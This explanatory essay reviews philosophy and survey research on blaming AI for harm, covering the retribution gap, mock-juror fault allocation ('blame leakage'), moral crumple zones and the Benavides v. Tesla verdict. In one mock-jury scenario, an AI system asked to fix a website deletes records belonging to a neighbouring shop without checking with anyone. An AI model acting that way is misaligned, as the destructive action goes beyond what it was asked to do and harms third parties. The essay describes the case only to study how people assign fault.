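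If the facts about who is responsible don't depend on how we hold people responsible, surveys can reveal only what people believe about responsibility, and those beliefs may be wrong. Strawson's approach instead explains being responsible through our practice of holding people responsible, which makes ordinary reactions part of the evidence about who is responsible. Even so, small children would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Defenders of the approach therefore add that a reaction must be fitting, so they still have to explain when blaming a careful developer, or a machine, would be fitting.

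## What ordinary blame of machines shows about the responsibility gap

Defenders of the responsibility gap conclude that after some AI harms nobody deserves blame. Even if they are right, people may still blame someone, as villagers do when they blame a witch for a failed harvest that was nobody's fault. Researchers can use surveys to test whom people blame, and on Strawson's approach the answers are also part of the evidence about who deserves blame.

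### The retribution gap

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), builds an argument on the difference between these claims. Retribution means punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it, in proportion to what they did, whether or not this deters or reforms anyone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people want to punish that agent or someone responsible for it.
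2. As robots take on more work, they will cause more such harms.
3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or the companies and programmers behind them.
4. In some cases, neither the robots nor the people behind them will deserve it.
5. People will then want retribution when there is no fitting target for it, which is a retribution gap.

Danaher thinks this gap is harder to close than a gap in compensation. A law can make a company pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay instead, but neither satisfies someone who wants a culprit to suffer. Danaher also holds that retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so a company that was merely careless could deserve blame without deserving retribution. When a large team builds a robot, each member may deserve so little punishment that it would seem out of proportion to the harm.

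A believer in retribution could reply that nothing is missing in such a case, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this but expects that the frustrated desire to punish will cause trouble. People might punish scapegoats, or lose trust in a legal system that keeps finding nobody guilty.

The argument depends on people wanting retribution, not just safety or repair. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off, and paid more attention to what offenders deserved than to deterrence. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2023 draft) objects that the evidence is mixed, because other psychologists have found that punishment serves social purposes.

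People might also be content to punish the machine. Danaher gives the example of Basil Fawlty, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. If punishing the machine satisfied most people, their desire for retribution would have a target, though not a fitting one. Danaher replies that they would be tricking themselves, and that manufacturers might design robots to attract blame that the manufacturers deserve.

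### A war crime by a robot pilot

Sparrow wrote that people "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible robot. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested this claim with a version of his example. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after attention and language checks. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot was Woods, "an experienced human pilot", in half of the conditions and EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions", in the other half.

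Each participant read one version and rated how wrong the bombing was, then how causally and how morally responsible the pilot and the general each were. Each rating used a separate seven-point scale. The study included no questions about punishment.

Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less morally responsible than the human pilot, but its average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale overall, and in the United States and Germany separately. In Japan, its average was not clearly above or below the midpoint. The table shows the size of each difference in standard deviations.

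| Moral responsibility | All | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, lower for the robot | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General, higher when he sent the robot | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Average of pilot and general, difference between versions | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.22 (not significant) | 0.33 (not significant) |

In Kneer and Christen's comparison of the two generals, people therefore held the one who sent a machine more responsible. This contradicts their claim that people "partly exculpate" humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system. They did find that people held the general who sent the robot less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb, but the general and the pilot did different things.

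The humans' combined responsibility did fall in one sense. The average for pilot and general barely changed, and in the robot version part of it went to a machine. But this happened because the story had one human fewer, and participants did not excuse anyone who was in both versions. The averages may also differ more than they seem to. If the two groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the overall difference is:

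√(4 / 307) ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.4, which would be noticeable.

These results are good evidence against the claim that people find nobody to blame for such a harm, but weaker evidence for a retribution gap. Participants did not learn whether General Smith had tested the weapon or knew that it might kill prisoners, so they could reasonably have thought him reckless. To show that people blame someone even when nobody deserves it, researchers would have to describe a general who took every sensible precaution.

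Responsibility ratings also can't be used to measure punishment. Kneer and Christen cite Feier and colleagues (2022), who found that superiors escape more punishment when they delegate a task to a machine than when they delegate it to a person. People might hold a general more responsible for sending a robot than for sending a person, and still punish him less.

### Wanting to punish a machine without expecting it to work

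Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked about punishment directly. In their main survey, 3,315 Americans each read about an offence in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The offender was either completely autonomous or supervised by a human. Participants rated the offender's responsibility, the punishment it should receive and its awareness of what it was doing on four-point scales, reported below as 0 to 3.

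| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Before reading the story, participants assigned to a machine also rated what punishing one would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they doubted that punishment would serve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They were more optimistic only about reform, since they thought a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay damages, or have physical independence (−0.55), without which a prison sentence for a machine is hard to imagine.

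Lima and colleagues conclude that people contradict themselves by wanting to punish machines while thinking that punishment would fail. Averages alone can't establish this, because one group might want punishment while another doubts that it works. The ratings for punishing machines had a standard deviation of 1.28. If equal numbers of participants had chosen each of the four points on the scale, the standard deviation would have been 1.12, so answers must have been concentrated towards the two ends. The researchers also note that many participants chose no punishment at all.

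Participants who expected punishment to deter machines or to serve retribution also tended to want more of it (correlations of 0.34 and 0.28). The conflict is therefore milder than it appears from the averages, but it remains. Belief in deterrence accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in how much people wanted to punish (0.34² ≈ 0.12), so a good number of participants probably wanted a punishment that they expected to achieve little.

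Lima and colleagues suggest that these people may hope to reform the machine. Their data count against this, because believing that machines can reform was practically uncorrelated with wanting to punish them (−0.02). They also suggest that punishing a machine could teach humans that an act is wrong. The survey questions covered only deterring the machine, so they can't test that idea.

People who hold machines responsible, or want to punish them, might be mistaken. Their judgments might instead be evidence about what responsibility is, which philosophers should take into account. Or their blame might be useful mainly as information about what went wrong, regardless of who deserves the blame.

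### Whether resentment toward a machine is a mistake

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the wish for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone when a robot causes harm and no one is clearly to blame. He compares this wish to implicit bias, in that people may be unable to stop having such intuitions but can take responsibility for them.

Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, asks whether resentment toward AI can be fitting, meaning that there is the right kind of reason to feel it. He starts from Strawson's idea that resentment responds to ill will or disregard in how someone treats us. A passenger who spills a drink on you during turbulence has an excuse, unlike one who smirks and pours it on you. Small children are exempt rather than excused, because even when they act on purpose, they are not yet the kind of agent that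 can fully deserve resentment.

Tollon thinks current AI systems are exempt as well, based on three senses of responsibility from the philosopher David Shoemaker. Attributability requires that an act express what the agent cares about, and AI doesn't care about anything. Answerability requires judging reasons and being able to justify a decision, but AI can at most give a technical explanation. Accountability requires being able to consider other people's interests, which AI can't do either. You can be annoyed that your phone froze before you could buy something, but it would make no sense to want revenge on it.

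Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) that an AI system's actions can express a "quality of will". Whether they are right depends largely on whether having goals is enough for that. A self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians seems to give the pedestrians' interests too little weight, which is what people resent in a reckless driver. Tollon would answer that any values the car embodies come from the people who designed and deployed it. That answer is convincing when designers set the priorities, but less so when the system learned priorities that nobody intended.

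Even if resentment toward a machine is unfitting, telling people so may not end it. Tollon accepts that someone who sees a driverless car hurt a pedestrian may be left with anger that has no fitting target. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) describes a second harm that victims may suffer when they cannot make sense of the first. People make sense of a harm partly by adjusting their resentment as they learn about the motives and character of whoever caused it. An AI system can disrupt this process, so victims may suffer the second harm whether or not there is a responsibility gap.

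If people blame machines because they overestimate the machines' minds, understanding machines better should reduce the blame. Participants in the 2021 survey thought the machines were barely aware of their actions, but many still wanted to punish them, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. A stronger test would be to teach a random half of participants how a system works and check that they understood. If they wanted to punish it as much as the other half did, false beliefs about its mind would not be the explanation.

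Kraaijeveld's view could still be right despite that result, because a bias can persist in someone who knows better. The view would be less plausible if people's blame for machines reliably tracked what matters morally. The evidence is mixed. Meier and colleagues found that people blame a machine more when it breaks a norm, as they do with a human. But Danaher reports that people hold a robot less responsible when it looks less human, and blame it less when it explains what it is doing. Appearance should make no difference to blame, but an explanation might reasonably matter if it gives the people nearby a chance to step in.

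### What blaming a machine can achieve

Blame may be useful even when nobody deserves it. Kneer and Christen write that nobody defends the view that people should blame robots, but Altehenger and Menges (2024) come close to defending it in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*. They argue that even if AI systems are not blameworthy, people have some reason to blame them, though other reasons may outweigh it.

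They argue that blame does several useful things, most of which don't require a target that understands. A pedestrian who condemns the self-driving car protests that pedestrians' safety matters and shows other people which rules she supports. She may also start a conversation about how such cars should behave. People condemn long-dead slaveholders without expecting a reply. People can also blame by withdrawing trust, as when users stop relying on a planning system after it neglects the task they gave it. A system that learned from criticism could even change its behaviour in response.

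Altehenger and Menges exclude retribution as a reason for blaming AI, because blame does not seem to harm present systems and because both authors doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself. They think the lack of harm also removes a common objection to blaming the innocent, since blaming an innocent person is unfair partly because it hurts.

Their view is compatible with Tollon's, because he asks whether resentment fits its target and they ask whether blaming does any good. Their view may also explain part of the conflict in the 2021 survey. Someone who wants to punish a robot as a protest, or to show solidarity with its victim, can consistently believe that the punishment will neither deter the robot nor give it what it deserves. The survey included no questions about protest or solidarity, so this explanation is still a guess.

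Blaming the machine could distract people from the company. Altehenger and Menges accept that this will sometimes be a reason to blame only the company. They add that sometimes there is no culprit whom blaming the machine would protect, and that sometimes a victim needs support at once while the real culprit is out of reach. Evidence that blaming a machine makes people less willing to pursue its maker would weaken their case considerably. So far, experiments with separate ratings have not clearly found this effect.

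Their case would also weaken if blaming the company served the same purposes just as well. Lima and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether people want to punish a machine less after its manufacturer has been punished, which could help settle this. If people no longer wanted to punish the machine, they were probably treating it only as a substitute for the manufacturer.

### Whether people's judgments can correct the theory

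Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign to anyone in a case and how much robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. On this definition, whether a gap exists depends partly on intuitions about the case, so a philosopher could close one by revising the theory.

The surveys do suggest that ordinary people may not accept Sparrow's rule that only something able to suffer punishment can be responsible, and this is the one revision they support. Participants in the three-country study gave the robot pilot substantial responsibility. Those in the American survey gave machines some responsibility while doubting that punishing them could achieve retribution.

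Participants may also have meant something weaker by "responsible". Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility first so that participants would keep it apart from moral responsibility, and the answers to the two questions did differ. This reduces the problem but may not remove it, because participants could still have called the robot "morally responsible" to mean that it did something terrible, without implying that it deserves anything.

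This use of surveys would fail if the intuitions were not robust. Kneer and Christen suggest showing the same people both the human and the robot pilot, since comparing two cases tends to reduce bias. If the robot's rating then fell close to the bottom of the scale, philosophers would have little reason to revise a theory to fit the original, higher rating. But earlier researchers found similar results with different questions and with answers in participants' own words, which suggests the intuitions are robust. Agreement between the three countries also supports this, although all three are rich, educated democracies.

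Neither survey tested the intuition that the responsibility gap depends on most, which is that someone ought to be responsible for some harms even when everyone took proper care. An experiment could compare the death of the patient whose tumour Cedar's carefully tested program missed with a death from a rare disease that no doctor could have detected. Participants would rate each party's blame and then say whether somebody ought to be responsible.

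If people were equally content in both cases to say that nobody was responsible, that would count against the idea that AI harms create a special gap. If they cleared everyone involved in Cedar's case but still insisted that somebody ought to be responsible, they would share the intuition behind the gap. If they blamed Cedar, they would probably be applying a standard that leaves no gap, and philosophers would still have to ask whether that standard is fair.

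### Blame as a report of what went wrong

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) set aside the question of what blame the machine deserves. They agree that AI systems cannot be responsible and that companies may use them to avoid blame. But they think institutions waste information when they dismiss public anger at an algorithm as irrational, and they propose sorting that anger into three kinds.

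| Kind of blame | Example of what people say | What Killoran and Park think it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The system was not transparent or explainable enough |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The design took decisions away from people who should have made them |
| Condemnation | "it should never allow that to happen" | The outcome violated a moral or safety norm |

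Their opening example is nH Predict, software that predicts when a patient will be discharged. Under their scheme, a family that complains that nobody can explain the predicted date is expressing ignorance, and the remedy would be a better explanation. A nurse who says the software left no room for clinical judgment is complaining of diminished control, and the insurer should look at its rules for staff. Someone who objects that no program should ever end a sick person's care is condemning the practice itself, and a better explanation of the prediction would not answer that complaint.

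The proposal appeared as an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Killoran and Park draw on earlier research, including Killoran's doctoral dissertation, but present no new data. They give no rule for sorting a complaint that fits two categories, such as "nobody could explain it or stop it", and no evidence that different readers would sort complaints the same way. They leave it to future research to connect the three kinds of blame with legal outcomes.

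To be useful, a kind of complaint must be more common when the corresponding failure really occurred. Suppose that in 30 of 100 incidents staff had no way to overrule the software. People complain of diminished control in 60 per cent of those incidents, which makes 18, and in 20 per cent of the other 70, which makes 14. An investigator who receives such a complaint can then estimate the chance of a real loss of control:

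18 / (18 + 14) ≈ 56 per cent

The complaint has raised the chance from 30 to 56 per cent. If people complained equally often in both groups of incidents, the chance would stay at 30 per cent, and the investigator would learn nothing about control from the complaints.

Researchers could test whether early complaints help diagnose failures by using incidents that investigators have already resolved. Readers who did not know the findings would sort the complaints into categories, and the researchers would compare those categories with the failures that investigators found. If the categories matched the failures no better than chance, sorting complaints this way would not help diagnose failures, although people's anger might still matter for other reasons.

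There is reason to doubt complaints from the general public. In the manual-mode experiments, people blamed a car's owner more just because a manual mode existed, so outsiders can misjudge how much control someone had. The public also learns about most failures from other people's accounts. Killoran and Park themselves give the plaintiffs' version of a disputed fact, that physicians had approved care and "nH Predict denied it", before reporting the company's denial. Readers who blame the software after reading that sentence are responding to the allegation and have no information of their own. Complaints from the nurses who used the forecast, or from patients who asked for an explanation and did not get one, would be better evidence of what went wrong.

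## Where blame goes when the law does not let the AI be at fault

In many American injury cases, jurors divide 100 per cent of the fault among the people and companies involved. An AI system cannot be assigned a share because it is not a legal person, so a juror who blames the software has to assign that blame to those people or companies instead.

Real verdicts don't show where the AI's share of the blame goes, because courts never ask jurors how much they would have blamed the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked mock jurors to divide fault twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it. They call it "blame leakage" when some of the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user instead of the company that deployed the system.

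### Four cases and three rounds

The 199 participants, all in the United States, each judged two of four cases, which produced 398 judgments. In every case, the victim loses $100,000 and sues both the person who used an AI system and Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed it. The last column of the table shows how often participants gave the AI itself some of the fault.

| Case | What happens | Judgments that gave the AI some fault (per cent) |
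|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them AI, and posts the recordings. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped. | 15.6 |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet, ignores its advice to see a doctor, and also fasts because a friend suggested it. The fasting damages his kidneys. | 9.5 |
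| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces passages for strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal. | 39.6 |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website. It deletes records belonging to the shop that shares the server. | 37.1 |

Before starting, participants learned the study's definition of fault. An action counted only if a reasonably careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. A surgeon meets all three conditions if he doesn't wash his hands before an operation and the patient then dies of an infection.

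In Phase 1, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In Phase 2, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In Phase 3, they learned the legal rules that turn percentages of fault into money and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

### Who blamed the AI

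Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both their cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. They did so mostly when the system had helped cause the harm. In the kidnapping case, nobody could show that the scammer had used the AI's recording, and in the weight-loss case, a doctor testified that the diet itself was safe.

Participants who blamed the AI disagreed about how it was related to its maker. In the data-loss case, one gave the system 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first", and gave the company no separate blame. Another gave it 35 per cent but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. If the law did not let the AI be at fault, the second participant would have a reason to move its share to the company that the first lacked, having already treated that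 share as partly the company's.

People who saw more of a mind in AI hardly blamed it more. At the end of the study, participants rated how well the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves (agency) and how much they can feel pain or pleasure (experience). The correlation with the fault participants had given the AI was 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and neither was clearly different from zero. Joo's first study found stronger correlations, but its participants rated the system in the story, while participants in this study rated chatbots in general. Two-thirds of the participants in this study also gave the lowest possible score to both pain and pleasure, which left little variation to relate to blame.

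### Predicting the order of fault but not the amount

The experiment also tested the Path Model of Blame on the kind of fault a court could use. Participants answered yes-or-no questions based on the model's steps, and Nguyen and colleagues used the answers to rank each party's fault. Parties that did not cause the harm ranked lowest, and those that caused it on purpose ranked highest. Parties that caused it unintentionally fell in between, ranking higher if they had either a duty to prevent the harm or the ability to do so, and higher still if they had both.

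The model predicted the order of fault well. In Phase 2, when two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally but differed in rank, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. Randomly shuffling each participant's percentages among the parties would have produced 58 per cent. The model was much worse at predicting amounts. Parties with identical answers received shares within 10 points of each other in only 37 per cent of comparisons, against 27 per cent with random shuffling.

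In the data-loss case, for example, the researchers wrote the facts so that both Z Inc. and the restaurant owner could have prevented the deletion, but neither had a duty to. The Path Model gives no reason to blame one more than the other. A juror still has to write down two numbers, and may think that a software company, more than a restaurant owner, should have anticipated the problem.

Real jurors would probably follow the model less closely than participants did, because participants read a one-line statement about each factor, such as whether the company had a duty, just before they divided the fault. Participants also saw their answers again in later phases.

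### Where the AI's share went

In the manuscript case, three participants initially assigned the same shares of fault: 40 per cent to the deployer, 35 to the user, 15 to the AI and 10 to the victim. Because the law does not let the AI be at fault, its 15 per cent then had to be reassigned.

One participant gave all of it to the deployer, which produced 10 for the victim, 55 for the deployer and 35 for the user. Another kept the three remaining parties in the same proportions as before, and explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Proportional rescaling divides each party's share by the 85 per cent that did not belong to the AI:

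victim = 10 / 85 = 11.8 per cent

deployer = 40 / 85 = 47.1 per cent

user = 35 / 85 = 41.2 per cent

This participant entered the rounded figures 12, 47 and 41. The last of the three entered 25, 30 and 45. The deployer's share fell by 10 points even though there was now more fault to distribute, and the victim's share more than doubled.

Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 of the 389 judgments that passed the check. In 71 of these (73 per cent), the deployer did not take on the AI's whole share. Part of the share went to the user but not the victim in 31 judgments, to the victim but not the user in 23, and to both in 17. Nguyen and colleagues ignored differences of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

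The 73 per cent figure includes every departure from full absorption as leakage, even proportional rescaling. Full absorption is a defensible standard, since employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, and in some places manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were careful. But a juror who rescales is no harsher on the victim or the user relative to the company than before. American courts also commonly rescale when one party cannot pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court raised two defendants' shares from 10 and 40 per cent to 20 and 80 for this reason.

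Proportional rescaling is therefore a better baseline for testing whether jurors shifted extra blame to the user or the victim. By that standard, they did so in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent): to the user in 13, to the victim in 10 and to both in 3. This excludes two judgments that gave the AI all the fault, because they contain no proportions to preserve. In most of the 71 judgments where the deployer did not take on all of the AI's blame, it still received roughly its proportional share or more.

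As a share of all 389 judgments, including those that never blamed the AI, the 26 come to:

26 / 389 ≈ 6.7 per cent

This kind of leakage affected about one judgment in fifteen, and removing the AI may not have caused all of it. People sometimes change their minds when asked the same question twice, and the study had no control group that kept the AI option in Phase 2. Keeping the option for a random half of participants would show how often people change their answers anyway. Participants could see their earlier answers, so they didn't change them because they had forgotten them.

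### What the victim of a $100,000 loss recovers

Leakage matters because each percentage point of blame is worth money. How much depends on the rules for the victim's own fault and for dividing liability between defendants. Under comparative negligence, a victim who is 10 per cent at fault recovers at most 90 per cent of the loss. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share, while under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything both defendants owe from either one.

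The table applies comparative negligence to the three participants' answers, assuming the deployer can always pay. When the user can pay too, the two rules for defendants give the victim the same amount.

| Fault of victim, deployer and user | User can pay, either rule | User cannot pay, proportionate liability | User cannot pay, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 55, 35 (deployer absorbs the AI's share) | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
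| 12, 47, 41 (proportional rescaling) | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25, 30, 45 (one juror's answer) | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In the first row, the user can pay, so the victim loses only $15,000, for the 15 points of fault that moved to the victim. The 10 points that moved to the user cost the victim nothing. In the last row, the user cannot pay and liability is proportionate, so the victim also loses $10,000 for those 10 points, or $25,000 in total.

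Joint and several liability recovers that $10,000 but not the other $15,000, because it does not change the victim's own share. It can also be hard on the deployer, which in the last row is 30 per cent at fault but pays three-quarters of the loss and has little hope of getting the user's part back.

Many American states use rules between these extremes, under which small shifts in fault can have large effects. Suppose that joint and several liability applies only to a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault, and the user cannot pay. A deployer that absorbs the AI's whole share has 55 per cent, so it owes the victim $90,000. Proportional rescaling lowers the deployer's share by 8 points to 47 per cent, so it owes $47,000 and the victim recovers $43,000 less.

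Courts already face a similar problem with employees. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury gave an employee 19 per cent of the fault and the employer 45. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent passed the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability. A court that treated an AI system like an employee would likewise add the system's 15 per cent to the deployer's 40, and jurors would not have to redistribute the system's share.

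The rules on a victim's own fault can be even harsher. In states that use contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing, so all three participants would have left the author without compensation. Other states bar recovery only when the victim's fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent.

### Whether jurors adjust fault to change the payment

If jurors know these thresholds, they might choose percentages to get the payment they want. Phase 3 tested this. A third of participants learned only comparative negligence and proportionate liability, under which payments change gradually. The others learned one rule with a threshold.

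Few people crossed a threshold. Those who had learned about one crossed it in 10 of 258 judgments (3.9 per cent), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 per cent) for those who had not. None of the four threshold rules had a significant effect separately, but together they made an outcome on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

Some of the changes look deliberate. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to allow compensation, and repeated the same explanation. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, though the case did not say so. None of the participants who crossed a threshold mentioned money as a reason.

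Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. The evidence is strongest for that rule. In 88 per cent of the relevant judgments, participants had found the deployer free of fault, so assigning it even 1 per cent of the fault would have made it liable for the user's share too. Learning the rule made participants only 0.6 percentage points more likely to end up finding the deployer at fault, though the confidence interval runs from −6.4 to 7.5. The evidence is weaker for the 51 per cent threshold, where the estimate was 6.8 points and the interval reaches 14.9. The proposal also would not help in the 23 judgments where blame shifted only to the victim.

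Real juries may respond more strongly. Eli Best and John Donohue (2012) found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 per cent of the blame in states where this would bar compensation than in states where it would only reduce it. Their study compared existing verdicts, so other differences between the states might explain the result.

### How far the mock jurors resemble real ones

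The researchers wrote the four cases so that the parties' shares of fault would fall near the legal thresholds, and this affects the leakage results too. They meant the victims to have between 10 and 50 per cent of the fault, for ignoring a warning, failing to make backups or sending a novel as an ordinary PDF. Participants could therefore plausibly shift some of the AI's blame to each victim, which they could not do with a pedestrian whom a robot hits on the pavement. The experiment shows that leakage happens, but 27 per cent is not an estimate of how often it happens in AI lawsuits generally.

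Participants also worked alone, whereas a real jury hears witnesses and lawyers and then has to agree on a verdict. Other jurors might persuade someone like the third participant to drop a 25 per cent share for the victim, or might come to accept it. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, many probably because they first had to pass a test on the meaning of fault.

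Z Inc. both developed and deployed the AI, so the study could not detect blame shifting between developer and deployer. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the two would normally settle the division between themselves by contract. That may be true for two large companies, but the division can still affect the victim if the deployer is a small clinic that cannot pay and the victim has not sued the developer. In the Humana lawsuit over nH Predict, the developer and the insurer belong to different corporate groups, so jurors who blamed the forecast could assign its share of the blame to either company.

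### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes blame the user of a machine without ever blaming the machine. The user can then become a moral crumple zone. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*).

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and coolant drained away. Operators in the control room thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that human error was mainly to blame.

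The operators did make that mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and a tank that stayed full misled them. Managers had known about the trouble with the clogged pipe for weeks but kept the reactor running. The official commission described these wider failures, but wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures". In Elish's view, the commission judged the operators by the control people imagined they had.

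Blame also moved to the operator after Uber's fatal test-car crash in March 2018. According to MIT Technology Review, the first headlines blamed Uber, but within days the coverage had turned to the distracted safety driver. A grand jury later indicted her for negligent homicide.

*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2022) provides experimental evidence of the pattern beyond a few famous accidents. People eligible for jury service read about a semi-autonomous car that crashed, or about a racially biased bail decision made with an algorithm. In each story, a machine passed control to a human shortly before the harm. Participants put most of the fault on the human, even when the handover left the person in a position where no one could be expected to do well. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally.

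The result was the same whether participants judged blame, cause or legal liability, so legal wording alone is unlikely to prevent the bias. In a final study, teaching people how badly humans perform after such handovers seemed to reduce it somewhat. Avery also found that participants assigned more fault to whichever party they thought more capable of moral judgment, which suggests that they blame the human partly because they see the human as the only one who could have known better.

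Blame leakage and the moral crumple zone overlap when the AI's share of the blame goes to its user, but they are different claims. Calling someone a moral crumple zone means they had too little control to deserve so much blame. Leakage means only that someone else's share rises when the AI is taken off the list, and that person might deserve the blame. For example, the editor in the manuscript case uploaded a friend's novel without permission, when he could easily have asked or written the feedback himself. Leakage can also reach a victim who never operated the system, like the shop owner whose files the AI deleted.

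### Who people think should pay

When people are asked who should pay instead of who is at fault, their answers are less favourable to companies. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2023), 572 participants judged how much the users and developers of machines should pay in legal damages across 37 scenarios. They expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. The amounts varied a lot between scenarios and depended partly on how wrong the act seemed and whether it had a victim.

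*Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), a handbook chapter, also reports that people expect developers to bear the largest share of liability in most cases, and that making AI systems legal persons may conflict with what the public wants. This is a problem for the most direct way to end blame leakage, letting juries assign the AI's share to the AI itself. That approach would also leave victims without that part of their compensation unless the system had assets or insurance.

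The findings on damages are compatible with those on leakage. Participants in the damages study were asked only about users and developers, so they could not shift any of the cost to the victim. People may also think a company should pay for more than its share of the fault, perhaps because it can afford to or because it profits from the product.

Valerie Hans (2000), whose work Nguyen and colleagues review, studied real jurors and found no support for the idea that juries make defendants pay simply because they are rich. The jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, which would also lead them to make companies pay more. They were also suspicious of injured people who sued, which might help explain why some mock jurors moved the AI's blame to the victim.

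### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a Miami jury had to divide fault between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on 25 April 2019. Autopilot can steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while the car went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

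The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Florida generally applies proportionate liability, so Tesla's compensation implies a total loss of:

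$42.6 million / 0.33 ≈ $129 million

Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have sought the whole $129 million from Tesla, less any deduction for McGee's settlement.

Jurors could not assign a share of the fault to Autopilot itself. The plaintiffs attributed its behaviour to Tesla's decisions. They argued that the company should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" exaggerated what the system could do. A juror who blamed the software could accept these arguments and assign the fault to Tesla, or decide that McGee should have been watching the system and assign the fault to him. The verdict doesn't show how much of the fault assigned to Tesla or McGee began as blame for the software.

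Tesla blamed McGee for the crash, as it had blamed drivers in earlier cases. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury found Tesla not at fault, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The strategy worked only partly against Benavides's family, because the victims had done nothing wrong. If McGee had been the injured plaintiff, his 67 per cent share of the fault would have barred him from any compensation in most states.

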